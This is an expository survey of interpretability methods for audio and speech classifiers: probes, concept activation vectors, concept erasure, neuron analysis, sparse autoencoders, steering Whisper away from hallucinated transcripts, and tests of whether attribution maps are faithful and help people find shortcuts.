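An attribution map shows where in a recording the evidence for a label lies, but not which property of the sound the network responded to there. To find out, a developer can study the network's activations, the values it computes on the way to its output. For each recording, every layer produces a vector of activations, one from each unit, or neuron. A property such as background hum may correspond to a single neuron or to a pattern across many.

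Suppose a developer finds a neuron that is active whenever a recording contains hum. They don't yet know whether the neuron causes errors. To find out, they have to change its value and see whether the labels change. Even if the labels change, switching the neuron off is a good correction only if it fixes more labels than it breaks.

### Reading hum from a layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. To look for hum in the spoken-command classifier, the developers could mix a hum into half of a set of recordings, pass all of them through the network, and train a probe on the activations h of one layer:

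p(hum) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe detects hum in new recordings much better than chance, the layer contains information about hum.

The classifier may not use that information. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ for the strength of the "th" and h₂ for the loudness of the hum, and the next step computes

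z("three") = 3h₁ + c h₂

The probe can read the hum from h₂ perfectly whatever the value of c, but if c is 0, the hum has no effect on the score of "three". *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports this problem in language models, where high probe accuracy did not mean a model used the property for its predictions. Speech encoders are especially likely to contain unused information, because their developers usually train them before anyone chooses the labels.

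### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connected the probe to the label. They train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples, and take the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. This direction is the concept activation vector (CAV), v. For each recording x, they then calculate how fast the logit of label k rises as the activations move towards the concept:

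S(x) = ∇z_k(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of recordings of class k for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards hum raises the logit of "three" for 170 of 200 recordings of "three", the score is 0.85.

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. In the two-activation example, the CAV for hum is (0, 1) and S(x) equals c for every recording, so the score is 1 whether c is 5 or 0.001. A meaningless direction can also score 1, because S(x) here has the same sign for every recording whatever the direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random examples, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test rules out meaningless directions but not negligible effects, so a developer should also report the average size of S(x).

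Later work examined why the scores vary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that a CAV depends on the random examples and the training run. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes much of the variance to counting each recording as either 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a planted shortcut similar to hum. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of the captions replaced by random words. They measured how much each network relied on the picture itself by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at attribution maps instead, they identified the more important concept 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

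The method can also suggest the reason for an error. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. Its TCAV scores showed that a type of aneurysm more common in moderate cases also raised the score for "mild". A doctor wanted the network to give this sign less weight for mild cases, but Kim and colleagues did not test this change. For recordings of "tree" that the spoken-command classifier labels "three", a developer could replace z_k with z("three") − z("tree") to see whether hum raises the score for "three" relative to the score for "tree".

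*Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) applies the method to speech, with voice pitch as the concept. Pitch is harder to isolate than hum because a set of high-pitched recordings probably contains more women and more excited speech, so the CAV may also represent the speaker's sex or excitement. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled, and also shows that CAVs for one concept can be inconsistent across layers and depend on where in the input the concept appears. Comparing the same recordings with and without the hum avoids most of the entanglement.

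### Erasing the concept

S(x) describes only the effect of a small change. In amnesic probing, the tester removes the property from the activations entirely and measures how the output changes. For a CAV of length 1, the simplest way is to set every recording's position along the vector to the average:

h′ = h − (v · (h − μ)) v

where μ is the average activation vector. If this corrects many of the recordings of "tree" labelled "three", and removing a random direction does not, the developer has good evidence that hum causes those errors.

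Removing one direction may leave traces of the concept elsewhere in the layer, while removing many may damage other information. *LEACE* (2023) removes everything a linear probe could use to detect the concept, and changes the activations much less than earlier methods did. In BERT, a language model, removing information about a word's part of speech had the largest effect in layer 11, although probe accuracy was highest in earlier layers. A developer who tested only the layer with the highest probe accuracy could wrongly conclude that the information doesn't matter.

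If the output stays the same, the network may still use the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the same information may reach the output by another route, much as the second hiss in "six" made up for the loss of the first.

### Neurons that respond to particular classes

Probes and CAVs require someone to suspect a concept first. Another approach is to record what activates each neuron. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) did this in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* for a general audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. The model had learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of sounds.

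For each neuron, they calculated P_c, the share of recordings of class c that produced a positive activation. They divided each share by the sum over all classes to get Q_c, and calculated the entropy:

AAPE = −Σ Q_c log Q_c

A neuron that is active for 80% of recordings of "tree", 10% of "three" and 10% of "two" has an entropy of 0.64. One that is active equally often for all three words has the maximum, 1.10. A neuron that is active for 8%, 1% and 1% of those recordings also has an entropy of 0.64, although it is inactive for nearly all recordings of "tree". Kawamura and colleagues therefore took the 1 or 2% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those that were also active for a large share of a class.

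They found an average of 102 such neurons per class across eight datasets, and nearly every class had some. In a network of the same design trained on labelled sounds, there were 55 per class, and 87% of the classes had some. These counts depend on the chosen cut-offs, and any network has some neurons in its lowest 1%.

Neurons that responded to train recordings in one dataset overlapped more with the neurons for wind in another dataset than with that dataset's neurons for trains. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the train recordings contain wind noise. If so, the model may be using wind noise to identify trains. Anger and happiness also shared many neurons, perhaps because people express both with energetic speech.

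Kawamura and colleagues then set the output of 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness to zero. Accuracy fell for these two emotions and changed little for the others, while switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. The shared neurons therefore contribute to recognising both emotions. The experiment doesn't show whether they also cause the model to confuse anger with happiness, which would require counting those errors with the neurons on and off.

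On the GTZAN music collection, switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz raised a model's accuracy on country and pop, while switching off random neurons changed nothing. Kawamura and colleagues infer that the model had relied on the 26 neurons too much. But the random neurons may be active less often, so a fairer comparison would use neurons that are active as often as the 26. GTZAN also has only 100 clips per genre and known labelling mistakes, so the improvement needs confirming on other recordings.

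### Describing a neuron in words

In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) looked for descriptions of the sounds that activate neurons, which class names such as "anger" don't provide. They studied two small networks, one for music genres and one for instruments, that take 57 acoustic measurements of a three-second clip as input. Das and Hitzler converted some of these measurements into tags, such as "soft" for the quietest quarter of clips and "loud" for the loudest quarter.

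For each of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, researchers collected the clips that activated it to at least 60% of its maximum and the clips that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched for a combination of tags that fitted the first group but not the second, such as "bright and not rich".

Each description was tested on new clips and passed if the neuron activated strongly for at least half of the clips that fitted it. Nine descriptions passed in the genre network and ten in the instrument network. In a further test, clips that fitted the description produced significantly higher activations than other clips for seven of the nine genre neurons and nine of the ten instrument neurons.

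Most neurons therefore ended up without a reliable description, and the evidence for the rest is weak. The first test used only ten clips per neuron, so if five of them activate a neuron, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A Bonferroni correction would reduce the number of significant results in the second test to four and three. The task was also easier than it would be for a speech classifier, because the tags came from the same measurements the networks received as input. Das and Hitzler did not switch off any neurons, so their results don't show how the neurons affect errors.

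### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for neurons that are hard to describe is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. How often single neurons mix unrelated concepts is disputed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in language models contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

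A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixed properties. It rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The function σ here sets all but the largest values to zero. Each active feature adds its own pattern of activations to x̂, so a developer can set one feature to zero, pass the altered x̂ to the next layer, and see whether the label changes.

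*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. An investigator doesn't have to think of hum in advance, but does have to work out what each feature represents. The set of features may also be incomplete, so the network may respond to hum even if no hum feature is found.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two speech encoders, HuBERT and the encoder from Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Their main analysis used small versions of both encoders. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active at each moment.

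If the features reflect the encoder, training a second autoencoder from different random weights should produce similar ones. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as matching if the moments when both were active made up more than half of the moments when either was. The table shows the share of HuBERT features that had a match:

| Recordings used for comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
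|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

The abstract's claim that over 50% of features remain consistent holds for speech in the later layers, but not for the earlier layers or for everyday sounds. If a developer attributes an error to a single feature in layer 4, that feature may well be missing from the next autoencoder they train.

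### Naming and erasing speech features

Aparin and colleagues found features for laughter, whispering and sighs, and two in HuBERT that mark the beginning and end of speech. The last two could help investigate a fake-speech detector that relies on silence at the start and end of a recording. But the best whispering feature had an F1 score of only 0.6.

One attempt to name features automatically used a captioning model to describe the sounds that activated each feature and a language model to summarise the descriptions. This worked for alarms and birdsong, but a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking". Names like that are too general to explain why a classifier confuses "tree" with "three".

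Speech properties were also spread over many features. To erase the spoken letter "A", Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19%. Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had removed more than 27%. The abstract's figure of "only 19-27%" for erasing a concept combines these two results, although only the 19% measures erasure. Erasing information about accents took about 2,000 features. In language models, removing a few tens of features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender.

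Switching off one feature is therefore unlikely to correct the confusion between "tree" and "three". The erasure tests also measured what a separate classifier could still recognise from the altered activations. Like probes, they don't show what the encoder's usual tasks depend on.

People can check a feature's label more directly in a speech synthesiser, because they can hear the result of changing the feature. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing a feature labelled as laughter produced more laughter. Changing the features for the speaker's gender and speech rate also had the expected effects.

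### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

Whisper sometimes transcribes words in recordings that contain only noise or music. Changing activations while a model runs, to push its output in a chosen direction, is called steering. For *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the features of a non-speech recording whether Whisper would detect speech in it. They selected the 100 features with the largest weights β and shifted each against its weight:

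f′_j = f_j − α sign(β_j)

With α = 1, the share of non-speech recordings in which Whisper detected speech fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on read English rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. With α = 3, the false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate was 98.4%, so the correction depends on choosing α from a narrow range.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in more detail in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They attribute it to Whisper's training data, in which silence, noise and music from the internet sometimes came with unrelated text. They counted Whisper as hallucinating on a non-speech recording if the recording passed Whisper's own filter, which uses the estimated probability of speech and the model's confidence in its transcript. Linear probes partly predicted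 which recordings would pass, and worked best in the last layers.

They compared two ways of steering. The first adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations for recordings without hallucinations and those with them. The second shifts a few sparse-autoencoder features in proportion to their usual size. In the small version of Whisper, shifting 25 features in the last layer lowered the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. The table gives percentages for a larger version, where they shifted ten features per layer. Calm-Whisper is an earlier method that switches off or retrains a few attention heads, the parts of the network that calculate attention weights.

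| Method | Hallucinations, city sounds | Word errors, clear English | Word errors, harder English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.98 | 2.11 | 4.02 | 9.29 |
| Average difference, last layer | 90.21 | 4.11 | 6.73 | 5.62 |
| Autoencoder features, last layer | 30.68 | 2.38 | 4.87 | 42.87 |
| Autoencoder features, two layers | 19.88 | 3.70 | 7.58 | 59.92 |
| Calm-Whisper, heads switched off | 24.10 | 3.57 | 5.98 | – |
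| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 15.51 | 2.19 | 4.13 | – |

Steering the last layer alone increased word errors only slightly, but steering two layers nearly doubled the error rate on harder English, so the abstract's description of the increase as small is fair only for the last layer alone. Over all the non-speech test recordings, adding the second layer lowered the hallucination rate only from 29.03% to 27.33%, which is hardly worth the added errors.

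The damage to Chinese is much worse. Some of it comes from the autoencoder, which was trained without Chinese speech. Even without steering, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the Chinese error rate to 19.09%, averaged over the layers. A developer who tested the correction only in English would have missed the damage to Chinese.

These experiments show that a few features can control whether Whisper produces false transcripts, but not that those features caused the errors. Steering also adds values to features that were inactive, which may suppress the false transcript in a way unrelated to the original error. One test of the cause would be to reset only the features that were unusually active in a hallucinated recording to their normal values and see whether the false text disappears. As a repair, retraining a few attention heads gave fewer hallucinations and fewer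 English errors than any of the steering methods.

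## How can an explanation be checked?

Suppose the classifier labels a recording of "three" as "tree", and an attribution map marks the "th". The map is plausible, meaning it looks sensible to a person, because the two words differ there. But it is faithful only if the "th" influenced the label, since faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. A map that marks the silence after the word looks wrong, but it would be faithful if the classifier relied on that silence. A developer who trusted only plausible maps would therefore discard evidence of shortcuts.

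Comparing several methods doesn't show which map is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means unrelated orders. Sometimes methods disagree but are both correct, as occlusion and Shapley values are for the two hisses in "six". Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method depends on assumptions, such as what replaces a missing part, and that researchers should report these assumptions with the map.

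Agreement between explanations can also mislead. Wu (2025), in *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, searched for the parts of a recording that were enough to preserve a recogniser's transcript. Under the strictest criterion, 95 to 98% of the parts found for Google's recogniser also appeared in the explanation for another recogniser. But in a small sample, the explanations for Google's recogniser contained 86 to 93% of the recording, so even random selections of that size would overlap almost as much.

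### Removing what the map marks

To draw a deletion curve, a tester removes the parts of a recording in order of importance, starting with the most important, and notes the probability of the label after each step. With a faithful map, the probability should fall early. An insertion curve starts from silence and restores the parts in the same order, so the probability should rise early. Here is an invented deletion test for a recording with four parts:

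| Parts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The average approximates the area under the curve, so the map does better than a random one by 0.14. Beating a random map is a weak test, since a map that marked only the loudest parts would probably pass it too. Becker and colleagues used a stricter test for spoken digits by also removing the loudest samples as a comparison.

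*Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (Akbasli and Serin, 2026) used deletion curves to check occlusion maps for two classifiers of children's breathing. One classifier detects abnormal sounds, and the other distinguishes normal breathing, crackles and wheezes. The maps were made by replacing each of 96 patches of the spectrogram with a median value. Removing patches in the map's order instead of a random order reduced the area under the curve by 0.114 for the first classifier and 0.182 for the second.

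Deletion tests favour occlusion, because occlusion builds its map in much the same way, by removing parts of the input. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, where they test a model that detects faulty machines from their sound. They divided the spectrogram into five frequency bands, set one band at a time to zero, and measured how much the model's output changed. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the average importance each method gave the bands. The correlation was 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for integrated gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

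The averages don't show how much the results vary between machines. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.922 for a toy car and −0.253 for a toy train, so a good result on one kind of sound is weak evidence about another. The published p-values are hard to use because some weak correlations have much smaller p-values than strong ones for the same machine. It is also unclear whether Buck and colleagues removed the bands from the original detector's input, which would test an explanation of that detector, or retrained the detector without them, which would not.

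Masked recordings are also unnatural. A "t" consists of a brief silence followed by a burst of sound, so replacing the "th" in "three" with zeros might create something like a "t". The score for "three" would then fall partly because the mask added evidence for "tree". Repeating the test with zeros, noise and natural background sound would show whether the result depends on the replacement.

Some researchers retrain the model on masked recordings to get it used to them. But this tests what a new model needs, which may differ from what the old one uses. Akbasli and Serin had filtered out most of the sound above 1,800 Hz, yet for normal breathing, 67.9% of the original classifier's attribution lay above that limit, where only faint traces remained. When they blanked out this region and retrained, the AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.967 before. They conclude that the original classifier used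 the region but did not need it. If so, an unusual noise there could still cause errors in that classifier. The 67.9% is also only a share of the total attribution, so the region's effect on each output may have been small.

### Re-initialising the weights

A faithful map must depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, the tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain the trained model's output. It may just outline whatever stands out in the input, such as the loud parts of a spectrogram. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods fail, although their maps look convincing.

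In later experiments on photographs, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that one group of methods produces maps that do not depend on the weights of a network's higher layers. These methods change the rules of the backward pass and add up positive contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation also has its own rules for the backward pass, so a developer should check whether the maps from the version they use depend on those weights.

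Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that marked the wrong parts would still pass if its mistakes depended on the weights. Akbasli and Serin re-initialised only the last part of each lung-sound classifier. The new occlusion maps had a median rank correlation with the originals of 0.19 for the first classifier and 0.03 for the second, so the originals did depend on the trained weights. But the originals' correlation with integrated-gradients maps of the same trained classifiers was only 0.09 and 0.13. For the first classifier, the original maps therefore agreed less with another explanation of the same model than with occlusion maps of a partly random one. The deletion curves show that the occlusion maps are informative on average, but these correlations are a good reason not to rely on a single map.

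### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is an input that carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel a disturbance in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a small example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is the disturbance. The model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂.

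In a simple example, one microphone picks up both the speaker and a hum, and a second picks up only the hum. The speech signal s is 1 for "three" and −1 for "tree". In a recording of "three" with a hum level of 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and the model correctly outputs 6 − 5 = 1. Without the second input it outputs 6, so occlusion gives the second microphone an importance of 1 − 6 = −5, even though that microphone's input contains no information about which word the person said.

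*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) contrasts suppressors with confounders. A confounder influences both the label and another input, which creates a misleading association between that input and the label. Attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), many popular methods systematically give importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this can depend on how the tester defines a missing input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many methods also did poorly on artificial data with suppressors.

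These papers treat any importance given to a suppressor as a mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, for example, defines importance as a statistical association with the label, which a suppressor lacks. That definition is too strict for debugging. The model's output does depend on the second microphone, so a map that marks it is faithful. But it would be wrong to conclude from that map that the hum is a shortcut.

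The same can happen with a single microphone. A classifier might use the pause before a word to estimate background noise, then discount that noise in the word itself. A map would mark the pause, and a deletion test would confirm that it matters. A partial-input test on the pauses alone would help show whether they are also a shortcut. If the label can't be predicted from them, their role in the original classifier may be harmless.

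### Known locations

A tester who knows where the evidence is in a recording can check whether the explanation marks that place. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used TIMIT, a collection of read speech in which experts have marked the start and end of every phoneme. They trained a phoneme recogniser and explained its output for one sentence read by 630 speakers. For each phoneme in the output, they silenced random segments of the recording, noted whether the recogniser still output that phoneme, and used LIME to rank the segments by importance.

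They compared three versions of LIME. The basic one silenced segments anywhere in the sentence. The other two silenced only segments within a short window that moved along the recording, one using the experts' segments and the other using equal segments of 70 milliseconds. The table shows how often the correct segment was among those ranked highest:

| Version | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 3, random ranking |
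|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 40% | 62% | 67% | 6% |
| Window, experts' segments | 49% | 76% | 83% | 9% |
| Window, equal segments | 86% | 96% | 97% | 12% |

All three did far better than a random ranking. The advantage of equal segments is partly due to the scoring. A phoneme often overlaps two equal segments, and Wu and colleagues counted a hit if either one ranked high enough. This helped random rankings only slightly, but it could give much more help to an explanation that is often off by one segment.

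Wu and colleagues also used the explanations to study errors. The recogniser often replaced the vowel "er" with "uw" at two places in the sentence. The most important segments were mostly near the first place for women and near the second for men. This reflected where the errors occurred, since 64% of the women's errors were at the first place, compared with 47% of the men's. Counting errors in the transcripts would have revealed the same difference without the explanations. They add that phoneme recognition is a simple case, because complete speech recognisers also use context from distant words.

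### A benchmark for explanations in time

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested several explanation methods on five tasks with known event locations. They divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 altered copies. In each copy, they replaced 20, 30 or 40% of the recording with zeros or noise, in blocks of one, three or five segments. They ran the classifier on every copy and recorded the log-odds of the original label, log(p/(1 − p)).

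They then trained a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the classifier's log-odds from which segments are missing. They tried three kinds:

- Linear regression fits a weighted sum, as LIME does.
- Kernel SHAP also fits a linear formula, but it weights each copy by how many segments are missing, so that the results approximate Shapley values. Bolaños and colleagues dropped one of its usual constraints because it made the results worse.
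- A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can represent combinations, such as two segments of which either one is enough.

Each explanation's score was its location AUC, the chance that a random segment inside the event had a higher importance than a random segment outside it. Segments that overlapped the edge of an event were mostly excluded.

In one task, a classifier built on wav2vec 2.0 detected the word "little" in read sentences with 82% accuracy. All the explanation methods had a location AUC of nearly 1.0. In three other tasks, a general audio classifier detected speech, music or dogs. In the last task, a network counted the bass-drum hits in a sequence of ten drum sounds with 97% accuracy. The random forest scored highest on every task, which suggests that combinations of segments matter. Replacing segments with zeros worked better than replacing them with noise for speech,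 music and dogs, but noise worked better for drums.

The near-perfect scores for "little" show that these methods can find a word in a sentence. Bolaños and colleagues infer that the classifier needs the whole word, but a word of 300 milliseconds contains at most three segments. The test is too coarse to show whether the methods could find the "th" in "three".

Bolaños and colleagues also measured faithfulness by deletion. They masked the 1 to 50% of a recording ranked as most important and measured how far the score fell. On the drum sounds, SHAP was the best method by this measure but the worst by location AUC. They conclude that deletion can't replace checking against known locations, and cite the problem of suppressors.

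The conflict doesn't show which measure was wrong. Suppose silencing a snare drum makes the network count four bass-drum hits instead of three. The snare then affects the output, although the network should count only the bass drum. A map that marks the snare would score well on deletion and badly on location. Location AUC assumes the model uses only the intended event, so it can penalise a faithful explanation of a flawed model.

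A smaller objection is that a model may use only part of an event, such as the start of a drum hit, where most of the energy is. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit, the best method's AUC rose to nearly 1.0 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The benchmark's most important limitation for debugging is that it contains no known errors. For the keyword and the drums, Bolaños and colleagues explained only recordings that the classifier labelled correctly. For the other sounds, they kept only recordings whose scores for the target sound were in the top half. This was reasonable, because a model that makes a mistake may be using something outside the event, and then nobody would know which location the explanation should point to. But developers want to explain the mislabelled recordings. The keyword classifier was wrong on 18% of its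 test recordings, and the benchmark doesn't show how well the methods would work on those.

Another drawback of the random forest is that its importance values are never negative, so they show that a segment matters but not whether it raised or lowered the score. A developer needs that direction to explain why "tree" scored higher than "three".

### Planted coughs

A tester can also create a shortcut on purpose, train a model that uses it, and see whether the explanations reveal it. Bolaños and colleagues did this with IEMOCAP, the collection of acted emotional speech. They added a cough at a random moment to every utterance labelled "happy" and trained a classifier on the altered recordings. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943 on altered test recordings, compared with 0.761 for a classifier trained and tested on the originals. The increase suggests the classifier had learned to use the coughs.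 The random forest's explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92.

In the example Bolaños and colleagues published, the classifier trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to the cough, though it focused mainly on the word "great". Coughs were rare in its training data, so an added one may have disturbed it. A map that marks a cough therefore doesn't prove that a model learned the shortcut. The paper gives no location AUC for the original classifier, so it is unclear how much of the 0.92 comes from the shortcut.

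The same set-up could test explanations of errors. A tester could add coughs to angry utterances that the altered classifier labels correctly, then keep the recordings whose label changes to "happy". The added cough caused each of these errors, so a correct explanation should mark the cough.

Planted shortcuts are usually easier to find than real ones. These coughs accompanied every happy utterance, were loud enough to hear and lasted only a moment. A faint, continuous hum in 70% of the recordings of one class would be a harder test. Because the hum is present throughout each affected recording, a map of importance over time might show nothing unusual.

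### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bolaños and colleagues argue that their explanations would have exposed the coughs to a developer who didn't know about them. Experiments with images give reason to doubt this. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network labelled 97% of backgrounds correctly when there was no animal in the picture, and most attribution maps marked the background. But the maps did not help with wrong training labels, because the maps for a training picture looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

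Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user doesn't know what shortcut a network may have learned. They trained networks on dog photographs and X-rays after adding a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures in one class. They counted a network as using the shortcut if adding it to other pictures changed their label to that class more than 85% of the time. They compared these networks with clean ones, for which this happened less than 10% of the time.

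They compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. These are the results for tagged pictures:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, clean network | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
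| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. For the dogs, the maps in the two cases were almost indistinguishable. Guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through, had the highest similarity in both cases. It seems to mark conspicuous objects even when the network doesn't rely on them.

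All the attribution methods had trouble with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew about it. A map can mark the background, but someone looking there may not notice the blur. TCAV, which tests whether a named concept affects the label, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms, but its scores for other concepts did not reveal the shortcut.

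A user who doesn't know about the shortcut may also look only at pictures that don't contain it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut-using and clean networks on untagged pictures. They conclude that the user would not have noticed the shortcut from the maps. Their figures for the hand X-rays are harder to interpret. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, a similarity they class as weak. The maps therefore differed, but the maps of two clean networks might differ just as much, and they don't report that comparison.

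They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. For classifiers that used a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the outputs and 3 among those who also saw explanations but had no warning about possible shortcuts. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had the warning, only those who saw TCAV results gave a median rating below 3.

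Once a developer suspects a shortcut, an intervention tests that suspicion more directly than an attribution map does. Adebayo and colleagues themselves used interventions to establish which networks relied on a shortcut. Attribution would be most valuable for suggesting shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the evidence that it works is weakest for that use.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations do contain the necessary information, even if people can't see it. They criticise the similarity measure because, in their simple example, a perfect explanation scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. Instead, they trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a network that used a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, and held out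 30 of each for testing.

On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 72 to 83% of the attribution maps, compared with 50% for guessing. Among pictures that did not contain the shortcut, it was right for 84 to 90% of those from the affected class and 59 to 69% of those from other classes.

This is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in the maps. It doesn't show that a developer could find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 networks that used the same shortcut and 70 that didn't, and a developer would have to know the shortcut already to train those networks.

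It is unclear how far these results apply to sound. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and say that their findings may not carry over to data such as time series. A person might recognise a cough in the marked part of a recording more easily than a blurred background in an image, but steady noise or a slight difference in loudness could be just as hard to notice as the blur. A blind test would help answer this. One researcher could plant coughs, hum or clipped endings in the training data of some spoken-command classifiers and leave others clean. Other researchers would then try to identify the shortcuts without knowing which classifiers were altered or how. Half of them would have explanations, and half would have only the recordings and labels.

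## Do these tools help people find and repair faults?

A debugging tool may help someone work out why a model made an error, and it may lead to a change that reduces errors on new recordings. Diagnosis and repair need separate tests because either can happen without the other. A developer may correctly conclude that hum caused a model to mislabel a recording as "three", then choose a fix that causes errors on other words. Another may improve a model by adding training data without learning what was wrong with it. Much of the evidence on both diagnosis and repair comes from text and images.

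### Explaining the errors of text models

In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two tools for diagnosing recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal vector after each word. DeepSeer sorts these vectors into 40 groups, lists the words that typically lead to each group, and shows the label the network would give after each word of a sentence. The other tool, LIME, gives each word one weight for the whole sentence.

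Fourteen graduate students used DeepSeer and fourteen used LIME, and both groups could search the same training data. The network either sorted news articles by topic or separated sincere questions from insincere ones. After half an hour with the network, each participant had ten minutes to explain why it had mislabelled five sentences. The table gives averages per participant.

| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
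|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations, both tasks | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Reasonable explanations, questions | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Reasonable explanations, news | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Words correctly blamed | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed | 0.9 | 3.5 |

Participants using LIME blamed more wrong words than right ones. One participant using DeepSeer noticed that the network's prediction was "sports" at the word "football", then changed to "world" at "UK" and stayed there. LIME can't show this sequence because it gives each word only a single weight.

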